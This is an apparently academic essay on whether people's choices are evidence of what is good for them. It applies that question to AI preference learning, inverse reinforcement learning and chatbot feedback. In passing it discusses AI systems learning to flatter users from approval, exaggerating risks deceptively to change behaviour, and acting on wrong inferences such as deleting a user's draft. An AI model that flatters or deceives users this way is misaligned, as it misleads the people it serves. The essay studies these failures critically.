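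In his own objection, Hersch grants all of this but argues that the same platitudes also support other measures of welfare, such as surveys that ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. People can often answer these surveys competently, but not always. In one experiment, finding a dime on a copying machine made people report being much happier with their lives as a whole. If choices and surveys both pass the test but their results conflict, Hausman's account gives no reason to favor choices.

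Such disagreements can be large. Hersch discusses a study of colonoscopies by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman, in which patients reported their pain throughout the procedure and evaluated it afterwards. Their later evaluations, which Hersch treats as preferences, barely correlated with how long the procedure lasted (0.03), but correlated much more strongly (0.67) with the average of the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes.

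Suppose one procedure involves ten minutes of pain at level 8, and another is identical but continues for five more minutes at level 2. The second involves more total pain, 90 units against 80. But the average of its worst and final pain is 5, compared with 8 for the first, so patients whose preferences follow this average would rather repeat the longer procedure. Someone who thinks welfare depends on how each moment feels will say these patients prefer what is worse for them, but someone who thinks welfare consists in getting what you prefer may disagree. A policy-maker who refuses to take sides can't say which procedure is better. Hersch allows that preferences may be easier to measure, or that using them may show more respect for people's autonomy, but neither makes them a better measure of welfare.

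The company behind Mara's app could face the same choice. It logged her watching forty-one videos, but she might say in a survey the next morning that she wishes she hadn't. The claim that preferences are evidence of value doesn't by itself favour training on the log over the survey.

Hersch seems right about what follows from complete neutrality, but some conflicts can be settled without a theory of welfare. For example, the app's autoplay undercuts Mara's log as evidence of what is good for her, whether her good consists in pleasure, informed preferences or health. Nothing obviously undercuts the evidence in this way in the colonoscopy case, because the dispute is over whether the pain patients lived through matters more than the pain they remember.

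### Whether users and paid raters meet the conditions

Chatbot users usually choose for themselves, so they often meet the condition about self-interest. Whether they are good judges depends on what they asked. Someone who chooses between two pancake recipes has probably made pancakes before and will find out if she was wrong when she makes them, but someone who asks about chest pain and picks the more reassuring answer may have no idea which one is correct.

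Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that errors in people's preferences are systematic. People reward agreement more consistently than correction, particularly when the correction threatens their identity or status, so training on approval teaches a system to flatter. Many people are also wrong about basic facts. In surveys, typical respondents in rich countries underestimate how many of the world's children have been vaccinated. A user who wants accurate answers may still prefer one that matches her mistaken belief.

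Paid raters don't meet the condition about self-interest, and it would be worse if they did. A rater who thought only of her own good while comparing two answers about a stranger's tax return should pick whichever one let her finish sooner. Since raters mostly judge answers against instructions, a better condition for them is that they are honestly trying to answer the question they were asked. They also need to be competent. Kazeev and Phan point out that raters who lack expertise go by how fluent, confident and long an answer is, or by how plausible it looks. An honest rater who knows nothing about tax will therefore provide good evidence of which answer sounds better, while an accountant could provide evidence of which one is right.

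Even a user who meets both conditions is a guide only to her own good, as Lonnie was when he bought his shirt.

### A man who knows the risks

A learner might follow people's preferences because they are evidence of value, but the constitutive view and the authority view, on which people are entitled to decide for themselves, offer other reasons. The three views have different implications when a well-informed adult wants something that harms only him.

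Henrik knows more about tar than his doctor does. He has seen his scans and expects smoking to shorten his life by several years, but he has calmly decided to continue. He smokes on a balcony where nobody else breathes the smoke, and he asks an AI assistant to reorder his tobacco every month.

On the evidential view, the assistant should treat Henrik's wish as evidence about whether smoking is good for him and weigh it against everything else it knows. He may know things it doesn't, such as how much he enjoys the first cigarette of the day. Suppose men like Henrik are three times as likely to want to continue if smoking is better for them overall than if it is worse. If the other evidence favours quitting by 20 to 1, the odds that he is better off smoking are 3 to 20, a probability of about 13%. In *Why Satisfy Preferences?* (2012), Hausman argues that where preferences aren't good evidence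 of welfare, there is little reason to satisfy them. That suggests the assistant has little reason to place the order.

Many people would object to a machine overruling a competent adult like this, and the evidential view doesn't explain why they are right. The view also implies that the assistant needs to consult Henrik's wishes less as it finds better ways to predict what is good for him, and would have no reason to consult them at all if it already knew everything that was good for him.

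In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) distinguishes three versions of the constitutive view. A person's welfare might consist in the satisfaction of her actual preferences, the preferences she can form with accurate information and careful judgment, or the preferences she would have with complete information and unlimited powers of reasoning. The third is related to Railton's idea of an imagined adviser, Lonnie-Plus. Fumagalli defends the second, informed preference theory.

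Henrik's preference appears to qualify as informed, so on this theory the assistant should order the tobacco. Smoking damages his lungs, but if he has taken that into account, smoking needn't make his life worse for him overall. The assistant should still find out what else he wants. If he cares more about seeing his granddaughter graduate in eight years than about smoking, the tobacco may frustrate his stronger preference. His choices are still useful evidence on this theory, but they are evidence of his informed preferences rather than of some separate good.

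In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare* (2012), Hausman argues that satisfying even informed and rational preferences does not constitute well-being. Pach illustrates a similar objection with Daniel, who lives in Rotterdam and prefers a bridge to a tunnel. The city builds a bridge, and he feels indifferent when he finds out. His preference is satisfied, but it is hard to see how he is any better off. The simplest version of the preference-satisfaction theory also implies that the woman who drank the arsenic to save millions of people sacrificed nothing, because it holds that getting what you prefer is always good for you.

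Informed preference theory is also hard to apply, because someone must decide how much information is enough. Critics say this requires assumptions about what is good. Fumagalli replies that information and consistency come in degrees, and that the standard can reasonably vary with the person and the choice. This reply may well save the theory, but it leaves engineers without a fixed standard to program.

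The most familiar answer is that the decision is Henrik's. On the authority view, the assistant should make sure that he knows the risks and then place the order, even if it is certain that smoking is bad for him. Hersch mentions two reasons of this general kind for governments to follow preferences, neither of which depends on whether people choose well. They are respect for autonomy and the democratic idea that a government should carry out the will of the people.

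But this view supports obeying Henrik's instructions far better than it supports learning from choice data. A million other smokers' purchases don't entitle anyone to order tobacco for Henrik, and accurately predicting that he would say yes isn't the same as his saying it. His right to decide also doesn't oblige others to help, since a friend can accept that Henrik may smoke and still refuse to fetch his cigarettes. Authority is also irrelevant to much of what raters do, because nobody is entitled to decide which of two explanations of photosynthesis is correct.

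An assistant could accept part of each view by separating what it does for Henrik from what it learns from him. It could order his tobacco because he is entitled to choose, without counting the order as evidence that smoking would be good for his neighbour. A system can't make this distinction if its training counts every completed order as a success.

### Getting an "ought" from an "is"

Some critics reject the whole project of learning values from behaviour, however reliable people's desires may be. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) relies on a principle that goes back to Hume. In a recent formulation by Daniel Singer, no valid argument leads from non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion. Premises about what people do therefore never entail what anyone ought to do. For example, the fact that people behave in racist ways doesn't show that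 they ought to. The paper illustrates this with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to converse from Twitter users and began to reply in kind after some of them sent it racist and misogynistic messages.

Collecting data only from unbiased people would not be a simple solution. Kim and colleagues cite research on prejudices that people don't know they have, and other research suggesting that irrelevant factors sway professional ethicists' moral intuitions as much as anyone else's.

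Mill's defenders have a good reply to Moore that also works for the evidential view. Someone who treats a desire as defeasible evidence of value isn't claiming that the value follows logically from the desire, so the principle doesn't rule out the view.

However, the reply needs the linking premise that, in the relevant circumstances, people are more likely to want a thing if it is good than if it isn't. This premise is partly about what is good, and choice data alone can't establish it. If a learner starts by assuming that people are equally likely to want a thing whether it is good or bad, every choice it observes will have a likelihood ratio of 1 with respect to value, and even ten million choices will leave its beliefs about what is good unchanged.

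Kim and colleagues anticipate the added premise that "machines ought to have our values no matter what". They agree that it would close the gap but ask what could justify it, and it is hard to think of anything that could. The evidential premise is much more modest. Oddie's account supports it by appeal to how things seem to the people who want them, Railton's by appeal to feedback, and Hausman's by appeal to platitudes. But each account also relies on some claim about value, such as that it is good for Lonnie to recover from dehydration. So a learner has to begin with some assumptions about what is good, and its designers can't get those from choice data.

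Kim and colleagues propose to get the principles from ethical theory. In their hybrid system, principles that philosophers have defended independently generate a test for each action the system might take, and machine learning helps determine whether the action passes. For instance, if a principle required an action to benefit people, data about their preferences could help show whether it does. Kim and colleagues accept observed preferences as facts for this purpose, but not as the source of the principles.

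Oddie's view and the hybrid system conflict over how to treat aversion to a principle. If nearly everyone who clearly understood what a principle required felt a strong aversion to it, Oddie could count that as evidence against the principle, whereas the hybrid system would treat the aversion as one more fact to use in its test. Which approach is better depends on whether we trust our theories more than our reactions, and philosophers have long disagreed about that for reasons unrelated to machines.

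Spizzirri (2026) extends this objection in *The Specification Trap*. Someone who picks option A over option B may be expressing a deep ethical commitment, acting on a whim, conforming to others, misunderstanding the options or trying to influence the system. The recorded choice is the same in every case. Spizzirri argues that more behavioural data cannot resolve the ambiguity, because what people choose does not establish what they ought to choose.

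His examples don't support this. Whether a choice came from a whim or a commitment is a question about the chooser's psychology, and more evidence can help answer it. Whims tend to pass, whereas commitments persist even when they become hard to keep. The gap between "is" and "ought" arises only once we know that the chooser is committed to something and ask whether it is worth being committed to.

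Spizzirri also considers the reply that a designer can assume a moral framework and use data to fill in the details, as assistance games do when they assume that a person has a utility function. He answers that this only moves the problem, because the assumption is itself a disguised normative commitment. But as a description of the person, the assumption is simply true or false. It becomes normative when a designer builds a machine to maximise that function. Russell makes this commitment openly in the first of his three principles, but he needs to defend it.

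### Preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to what they call the preferentist approach to AI alignment, which holds that a system is aligned if it satisfies people's preferences as fully as possible. They argue that people construct their preferences from more basic reasons and values, often when someone asks, and that these preferences depend on context and change over time. A system that aims to match a person's preferences therefore has no clear target when the person wants one thing at work and the opposite at home. The standard theory of rational choice can't help, because it concerns whether preferences are consistent, not whether they are acceptable.

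They also argue that some preferences are incomplete. Someone may be unable to rank a career in music against one in medicine because the two are good in such different ways. If she chose music half the time, the standard choice formula would give the two careers equal scores. But if she valued them equally, a slightly higher salary in medicine should make her prefer medicine, and it doesn't, so a single score for each option can't represent her preferences.

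Someone who holds the evidential view can accept most of this criticism, because she wants to learn about value and treats preferences only as evidence of it. But the criticism also affects preferences as evidence. If raters construct their preferences from reasons when asked, those reasons are closer than the recorded choice to whatever they know about value, so a learner would do better to ask them why they chose as they did.

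Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with standards suited to a system's role. A general-purpose assistant, for instance, should meet the standards of a good assistant, and everyone with a stake in those standards should help negotiate them. Kazeev and Phan also reject preferences as the target, but they don't trust the negotiation, because people who accept bribery as normal might agree on a standard that permits it. They instead propose fixed minimum requirements. The system's objective is competence, meaning that it really solves the user's problem, and it must pursue this objective while being factually accurate, honest and lawful. Developers would use something other than approval to check that a system meets these requirements, for example by scoring its forecasts against what happened. Systems that meet them could still adapt to different people and cultures.

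The floor would protect Henrik by requiring the assistant to tell him the truth about his chances. A system trained purely to improve people's outcomes might learn to exaggerate the risks of smoking because doing so makes smokers quit. Kazeev and Phan call this the paternalism loophole, and they close it by requiring honesty even when deception would produce better results. They seem to leave open whether the assistant should then order his tobacco, as one of the trade-offs above the floor.

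This proposal still relies on preferences. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines what counts as success, so a competent system has to find out what she wants. They also justify the floor as a statement of what people want from AI when they reflect. In doing so, they trust people's considered preferences over their reactions to particular answers. This is reasonable, but it needs the same kind of defence as any other claim that some preferences are better evidence than others.

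*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field should first say what it means by "value". Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment, published between 2016 and 2024, and scored each on questions such as whether it defines value, whether it recognises one basic value or many, and whether it treats values as measurable. Most didn't define value and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. The sample may exaggerate this, because every paper in it cites at least one of four influential works, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles. But the sampled papers are also among the most cited in the field, and if most of them never say what value is, they can't have defended a premise that links it to preferences.

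Hausman hoped to do without a theory of value, while Smart and colleagues want researchers to state one. A developer may not need a complete theory, but she needs to say what kind of good her data are about, whose good it is, and why people's choices should be a guide to it.

### A more limited claim

Preferences can then be one input to a learner's estimate of what is good, but only under certain conditions. Hersch's school uniforms example could meet them. Suppose a school lets its pupils wear cotton for one term and polyester for another, then asks which they would rather keep, and most choose cotton. The pupils know both fabrics and are choosing for their own comfort, which is what the school wants to know about. They would have noticed an itchy shirt within the hour. Nobody has advertised cotton to them or made polyester harder to choose. In similar matters, such as whether shoes pinch,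 people's choices generally agree with what everyone accepts is good for them.

The school can reasonably conclude that cotton is probably better for its pupils to wear. It should still ask the nurse about rashes, and the vote doesn't show whether cotton is better for the people who grow it. If the pupils had chosen from catalogue photographs, their vote would mainly be evidence of which shirt looked nicer.

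## Why choices alone do not show which desires mislead

The school could trust its pupils' vote because it knew how they had come to choose. A learner with only the votes would have to work out from them which ones to discount, and it can't do this without assumptions from another source.

### Three explanations of the same evenings

Suppose, to keep things simple, that whenever Mara could either read her novel or watch videos, she watches videos. At least three explanations fit.

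| What she wants | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| Videos more than the novel | She always picks what she likes best | Finding her more videos |
| The novel more than videos | She always picks what she likes least | Hiding her phone |
| Neither more than the other | A reflex makes her reach for the phone | Nothing, since either is fine |

The second explanation sounds mad, but it fits every evening as well as the first. All three also make the same predictions about every future evening, so watching Mara for longer won't show which is correct.

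Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put the problem in general terms. They call a person's way of choosing her planner. It takes a reward function, which represents what she wants, and returns what she would do in every situation:

$$\text{planner}(\text{reward function}) = \text{behaviour}$$

The learner sees the behaviour and has to recover the reward function. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return the same behaviour. Mara's evenings are therefore compatible with her loving videos, hating them, or caring only about something unrelated to them.

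The proof applies even to a learner who already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation and how the world would respond. It assumes that the person has a finite set of actions and doesn't choose at random. Watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments resolves some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, but this one can remain however many environments the learner sees.

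An assistant that doesn't know which explanation is right has no safe strategy. Suppose an evening of videos is worth 1 to Mara and an evening with the novel −1, or the other way round. If the assistant always chose the wrong one, she would lose 2 an evening compared with always getting the right one. Tossing a coin each night would reduce her average loss to 1, and no other strategy does better in the worst case. Mindermann and Armstrong borrow a general version of this result from Everitt and colleagues. Whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible.

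### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists often do. The hypothesis that Mara reliably picks what she hates seems needlessly complicated.

Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Start with the shortest program that reproduces Mara's behaviour, whatever it turns out to be. With a few extra lines, it becomes any of the three explanations:

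- For the reflex, use the program as the planner and set every reward to zero.
- For the Mara who chooses well, give a reward of 1 for doing whatever the program would do and 0 for anything else. The planner picks the highest immediate reward.
- For the Mara who chooses badly, make those rewards negative and have the planner pick the lowest.

No explanation of Mara's behaviour can be much shorter than these, because any planner and reward function that fit her behaviour can be combined into a program that reproduces it.

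This argument depends on the programming language. Mindermann and Armstrong assume a "reasonable" one, in which basic steps such as reversing a sign or running a planner on a reward function take little code. Someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation of Mara was the single character 0, which would make it the simplest. Computer scientists have no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but this assumption seems mild. Counting running time as well as code length still doesn't identify the correct explanation. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that the reflex explanation remains among the simplest, and that the other two do as well if planners can read the code of a reward function.

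The explanation we want is something like "Mara would rather sleep, but she is tired and the app starts the next video for her". Mindermann and Armstrong argue that such an explanation must be much longer than the three above because it has to describe human error in great detail. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation has to give the size of each such effect and classify it as an error, while classifying a willingness to pay more for tastier chocolate as a preference.

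They acknowledge that this part of their case is a conjecture, and I don't think the arguments for it are strong. Because a messy brain produces Mara's behaviour, the right explanation could be very long and still be the shortest one that reproduces everything she does. The three rivals would then have to be built from it and would be slightly longer.

But simplicity would still be a poor way to tell the right explanation from one with the opposite desires. If we reverse everything Mara wants in the right explanation, and change her planner so that it aims for the reverse of what she wants, the new explanation predicts the same behaviour and is about as long as the old one. This result doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is a serious problem by itself, because an assistant that accepted the new explanation would work to make Mara's life as bad as possible.

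### What counts as a mistake

In 2015 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the "easy goal inference problem". A learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find a reasonable approximation to what she wants. Christiano thinks even this version is far from solved.

Mara's table would include her answers to every question anyone might ask her. It would list her swiping at half past midnight and her saying at breakfast that she should have stopped, but it wouldn't show which was the mistake. She may have been weak at midnight, or she may have enjoyed herself and felt obliged to sound sorry at breakfast.

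Christiano points out that making a model's predictions more accurate, the usual way to improve it, doesn't help here, because even a perfectly accurate model of Mara would reproduce her staying up to watch videos. To help her do better than she does alone, an assistant needs a theory of her mistakes, which would identify the parts of her behaviour to drop. He suspects that such a theory would be at least as hard to write as a complete model of her behaviour. He also warns that if we ask what the human brain is optimising, the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which is not the answer people hoped for.

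He accepts that simple assumptions about error work well enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but they are much less likely to work for designing a city.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) shows how a learner with the wrong theory of people's mistakes can misread what they want. In its example, a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. Most of us would say that she underestimated the work. A learner that instead assumed she overvalued immediate rewards might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

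### How much a slightly wrong choice model matters

Any practical method has to assume a model of how people choose, and every such model is at least slightly wrong. This is a problem because small errors in the model can lead to large errors in the preferences inferred from it.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that small errors in a model of how people choose can lead to huge errors in the preferences inferred from their choices. Their result concerns tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as choosing how hard to fire a thruster. For any choice model and any record of actions, they can construct an imaginary person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation. Her most likely actions are the recorded ones, yet the squared error in her inferred preferences is more than half the largest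 possible. She departs from the model only at the exact actions in the record, so she might be especially drawn to a thrust of 0.4137 but not to one of 0.4138. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice.

They also prove a more encouraging result:

$$\text{expected squared error in preferences} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average error of the choice model}$$

The model's error is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model gets the person's choice probabilities exactly right. If *c* is 1 and the model's average error is 0.02, the expected squared error in preferences is at most 0.04, and halving the model's error halves this limit. The constant *c* is positive only if choices respond to preferences in an orderly way. Roughly, someone who comes to like chocolate more and more must not go back to choosing vanilla. Hong and colleagues found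 that this condition fails even in a simple navigation task.

In experiments by Hong and colleagues, more accurate models of how people choose consistently led to better estimates of what they wanted. Some experiments used simulated travellers on a grid who were short-sighted or underestimated the risk of slipping. In another, ten real people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Many crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The learner had to infer where they were trying to land, and its estimates improved steadily as the researchers moved its choice model from near-perfect play towards the way these people really played.

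Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic. They object first to how Hong and colleagues measure errors in preferences. On that measure, doubling all of someone's scores produces a large distance even though her preferences haven't changed, and a set of tiny scores is very close to its exact opposite. Skalse and Abate instead compare how two reward functions rank every possible way of behaving. Their distance is 0 if the rankings are identical, about 0.7 if the reward functions are unrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

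On this measure, the standard choice formula offers no protection against even tiny errors in the observed behaviour. If β is 1 and someone's score for tea is 0.01 higher than her score for coffee, she picks tea 50.25% of the time. If the scores were reversed, she would pick it 49.75% of the time. A slight error in the observed rate could therefore lead a learner to infer the opposite preference. However, people this close to indifference lose little when a learner gets their preference backwards.

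Skalse and Abate's result about patience worries me more. A learner that watches someone plan ahead has to assume how much less she values a reward for arriving later. They prove that if the assumed rate is wrong by any amount, the learner is not guaranteed to get within 0.5 of her true reward function.

Suppose a point tomorrow is worth 0.90 of a point today to Mara. She would be indifferent to a loan that gave her 900 points today and took back 1,000 tomorrow, so adding such loans to her reward function wouldn't change anything she does. A learner that assumed a rate of 0.91 would calculate that she lost 10 points on each loan. Even if the error in the rate were smaller, a large enough loan would make the learner's mistake just as large. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for mistakes about how the world responds to a person's actions.

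Given enough data, a wrong β is harmless by comparison, because it only rescales the scores and leaves the ranking intact.

Hong and colleagues give an upper limit on the choice model's average error. The limit shrinks as the assumed rate approaches the true one, but it can be very loose. With five possible actions, rewards of at most 1, and rates of 0.90 and 0.91, the limit is about 11. A model that guessed among the five actions at random would have an error of at most 1.6.

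Their experiments probably succeeded because the learner was given nearly everything about the goal in advance. In Lunar Lander it lacked only one number, the position of the pad, so its candidates included no reward functions with hidden loans. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidates this way might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the person's real preferences are still among them. That is easy to ensure in a game, but for Mara's evenings somebody would have to decide beforehand what she could possibly want.

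*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a person's way of choosing stays fixed, and considers people who are still improving, as Lonnie was. If the preference learner assumes only that a person's average shortfall from good choices eventually shrinks to zero, it can in general recover only the person's preferred action in each situation. It could learn that Lonnie prefers soda water to milk when he is ill, but not by how much. The paper bounds the error only under the stronger assumption that people follow the standard choice formula.

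### When irrational choices reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a learner can learn more from irrational people than from perfectly rational ones, provided that it knows how they are irrational.

In one simulation, a driver is about to merge into traffic. If she plans well ahead, she merges between two other cars whether or not she cares about speed, so her behaviour reveals almost nothing about that preference. If she plans only a short way ahead, she merges when she is relaxed about speed but swerves off the road to overtake when she cares about it a lot. The learner had to choose between four possible preferences. After watching the driver who planned least far ahead, it typically gave the correct preference a probability of about 50%. After watching the one who planned furthest ahead, it still gave the correct preference only 25%, no better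 than guessing.

Chan and colleagues found the same thing when they simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control, in small, randomly generated worlds. At the right strength, seven of them revealed more about an agent's preferences than perfect rationality did. Random slips can also help, because someone who always picks her favourite never shows how much she prefers it. The fact that Mara chooses videos on 70 evenings in 100 is some evidence of how much more she values one option than the other.

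However, the benefit depends on the learner having the right model of people's irrationality. When Chan and colleagues had the learner treat people's systematic mistakes as random, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. For example, when a short-sighted traveller walks to a small reward because she can't see a larger one further away, the learner infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the larger one.

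A model that treated people as short-sighted was often good enough, even if it was wrong about how short-sighted they were. But these results came from simulations, where the researchers had chosen the irrationality themselves and knew what each simulated person wanted.

### Learning the mistakes from data

Shah and colleagues tried to get a neural network to learn people's biases instead of guessing them. The network had to learn how a demonstrator turned goals into actions, then use this to work out her goals in new cases.

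Mindermann and Armstrong's result rules out doing this with no assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks, which they admit is a strong assumption. They then tried two versions of the method. In one, they gave the learner what the demonstrator wanted in some of the tasks. In the other, they assumed that she was close to rational, so they first trained the network to imitate simulated agents that planned perfectly and then adjusted it to fit the demonstrator.

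The demonstrators were twelve artificial agents with different biases, moving around small grids with seven good or bad squares. Shah and colleagues measured how much of the available reward an ideal planner would collect if it pursued the goals that the network had inferred:

| What the learner assumed | Share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| It knew the goals in some tasks | 90% |
| Demonstrators were close to rational | 86% |
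| Demonstrators followed the standard choice formula | 80% |
| Demonstrators were perfectly rational | 67% |
| Only that demonstrators planned alike across tasks | 3% |

The last version almost completely failed to infer what demonstrators wanted, yet it predicted their actions better. For the perfectly rational demonstrator, it predicted 72% of actions on new grids, compared with 64% for the version that assumed near-rationality. This is a small example of Christiano's point, because an engineer who compared the two on their predictions would have picked the version that was worse at inferring what demonstrators wanted.

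Learning biases also had a drawback, because the network planned imprecisely. When the demonstrator was rational, an exact model of rational planning earned 98% of the reward, while the networks built to learn biases earned less than 90%. But the exact model earned only 9% when an otherwise rational demonstrator chose with some randomness.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) takes the first assumption further. It proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the goals are known, then training a model to infer goals directly from behaviour, without modelling how people plan. This could work well for games and household chores, where researchers can tell people what to aim for. But researchers cannot assign Mara her goals for the evening, and if they ask her what her goals are, they have to assume her answer is accurate.

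### Don't all inferences need assumptions?

One might reply that this problem is not specific to preferences. Physicists face it too, since any history of the universe fits a "law" that simply lists everything that happens, and they proceed by making some assumptions.

We can obviously know what other people want, at least some of the time, and I think this is a good reply to anyone who concludes that we never can. Mindermann and Armstrong accept this, and infer that people must share assumptions about one another that go beyond a preference for simple explanations. They hope that a machine would need only a few modest assumptions and could learn the rest from data. Even the rule that whims pass while commitments persist is one such assumption.

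The comparison with physics is limited, because bad physical theories tend to get caught when they make a false prediction. The three explanations of Mara all predict the same behaviour, so observing her can't show which are wrong. But they imply different ways of helping her, and an assistant that had accepted a wrong one could go on hiding her phone for years without seeing anything it didn't expect.

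Evidence about what goes on inside people might help, since the theorem concerns only behaviour. But even Berridge, who judged his rats' pleasure by their faces, had to assume that licking their lips showed pleasure, not disgust. The assumption is very reasonable, but the licking alone doesn't establish it.

Mindermann and Armstrong call the missing assumptions "normative" and compare the problem to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". This seems partly right to me. The assumption that people usually get roughly what they are aiming for is an ordinary claim about psychology. But whether Mara's last video was a mistake may also depend on what she had reason to do, which psychology cannot settle.

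### What would play the part of the ruler?

Looking alone also doesn't show us when our eyes mislead us, but we can check in other ways. We can measure the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion, and if a wall looks red under a red lamp, we can switch the lamp off.

Measuring the lines with a ruler also relies on sight, but it works because whatever makes the lines look unequal doesn't also make us misread the ruler. Similarly, for a check on a desire to work, whatever distorted the desire must not distort the check in the same way.

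Suppose Mara's desires at midnight correctly indicate whether something is good for her 70% of the time, and her opinions the next morning are equally accurate. If their errors are unrelated and she began with even odds, she should be about 84% confident that something is good for her when both favor it. If they always make the same errors, their agreement leaves her at 70%. Her morning opinion is therefore a decent check on tiredness and autoplay, which don't affect her at breakfast, but a poor check on anything she absorbed as a child, which can affect both judgments.

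The 70% figure is harder to establish. We can find out how often people misjudge the length of lines by measuring the lines. To find out how often desires mislead, we need cases in which we already know what is good. Chan and colleagues faced a version of this problem even for preferences, and gave it as a reason for using simulations. If they had asked real people what they wanted, they could not have checked the answers without making assumptions about the biases they were studying.

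Hausman's platitudes give us some cases in which we can tell whether a desire misled someone. A doctor could count how often patients' cravings help them recover, and use that to judge similar cravings later. She couldn't do the same for people who chose a career in music over one in medicine unless someone first said which of them had chosen well.

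## How evidence from a desire is weakened or outweighed

Suppose researchers have counted how often someone in Mara's state wants videos when they would be good for her, and how often she wants them when they wouldn't. A learner can then calculate how strongly Mara's wanting them tonight suggests they would be good for her, and how much to weaken that conclusion when it finds out why she wants them.

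### One evening in numbers

The learner starts with a probability of 0.5 that videos would be better for Mara tonight than her novel. It knows that she wants videos with probability 0.8 on evenings when they are better for her and 0.4 on evenings when they aren't. When it learns that she wants them tonight, the probability that they are better for her becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 0.67$$

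Then it learns that autoplay is on. With autoplay, the probability that Mara wants videos is 0.9 when they are better for her and 0.85 when they aren't. Replacing the old figures with these gives a probability of 0.51 that videos are better for her. Autoplay is an undercutting defeater because it makes her desire a poor sign of what is good for her.

Now suppose that autoplay was off, but Mara regrets the evening the next day. She feels regret with probability 0.1 after evenings when videos were better for her and 0.5 after other evenings, whatever she wanted at the time. Her regret is a rebutting defeater, and it lowers the probability that videos were better for her from 0.67 to 0.29.

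| What the learner knows | Odds that videos were better | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| She wanted them | 2 to 1 | 0.67 |
| She wanted them with autoplay on | 1.06 to 1 | 0.51 |
| She wanted them and regretted it | 0.4 to 1 | 0.29 |
| She wanted them with autoplay on and regretted it | 0.21 to 1 | 0.17 |

Autoplay can move the learner's estimate back towards its starting point of 0.5 but not below it, while regret can move it well below. Her desire still raises the estimate when she regrets watching, to 0.29 from the 0.17 that regret alone would give. With autoplay on, the desire adds almost nothing, so the same regret leaves the estimate at about 0.17.

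If the learner thinks autoplay was equally likely to have been on or off, it should average the two sets of figures, which gives a probability of 0.58. A defeater can itself be undermined. Mara may have grown up among people who prized hard work, and may feel guilty after any pleasant evening. If she would feel regret half the time whether or not the videos were better for her, her regret is not evidence either way, and the probability returns to 0.67.

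Philosophers disagree about whether some desires count for nothing. Mark Schroeder, whose view McCormack discusses, holds that every basic desire gives a person some reason to act. On his view, we all have a tiny reason to eat our cars, because we want enough iron. Ruth's odd desire to drink a can of paint would also give her a reason to do so, though far weightier reasons would override it. McCormack thinks it gives her no reason. Schroeder means that desires create reasons rather than indicate them, but a learner must similarly decide whether a desire like Ruth's is outweighed evidence or no evidence. The difference would matter if the paint turned out to be harmless and tasteless. Ruth's desire would then favour drinking it if other evidence had merely outweighed the desire, but she would still have no reason to drink it if the desire was never a sign of anything good.

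### Disgust at ant larvae

The AI alignment researchers Wentworth and Lorell (2024) think that people reason about themselves in much this way, as they explain in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*. Someone may say that she thought she wanted a thing but found it dull when she got it. She is talking as if she had been wrong about her own values. Like de Font-Reaulx, Wentworth and Lorell treat the brain's reward signals as evidence, which they think people use to learn about their own values. By "values" they mean something in a person's mind that her words and choices reveal only imperfectly, so their proposal is about what people care about and not directly about what is good.

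In their example, a man eats escamoles for the first time, enjoys the taste, and concludes that he values them. When someone tells him that they are ant larvae, he pictures himself eating something that squirms, and his disgust lowers his estimate of their value. Someone else then tells him that they are very healthy. He feels nothing in particular, but he already believes that he values health, so he raises his estimate.

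Later he reflects that he is automatically averse to putting insects in his mouth, which would cause disgust even if eating larvae conflicted with nothing he values. So he reverses part of the downgrade, though he may still feel queasy. This is called explaining away. When an observation has two possible causes, learning that one was present makes the other less likely.

Some made-up numbers show why he should take back only part of it. Suppose he starts with a 20% chance that eating larvae conflicts with his values and, separately, a 50% chance that he has an automatic aversion to it. Either cause alone would disgust him 60% of the time, both together would disgust him 90% of the time, and nothing else would. His disgust then raises the probability of a conflict from 20% to 38%. If he becomes certain that he has the aversion, that probability falls to 27%. It would fall all the way to 20%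 if a conflict made no difference to how often someone with the aversion felt disgust.

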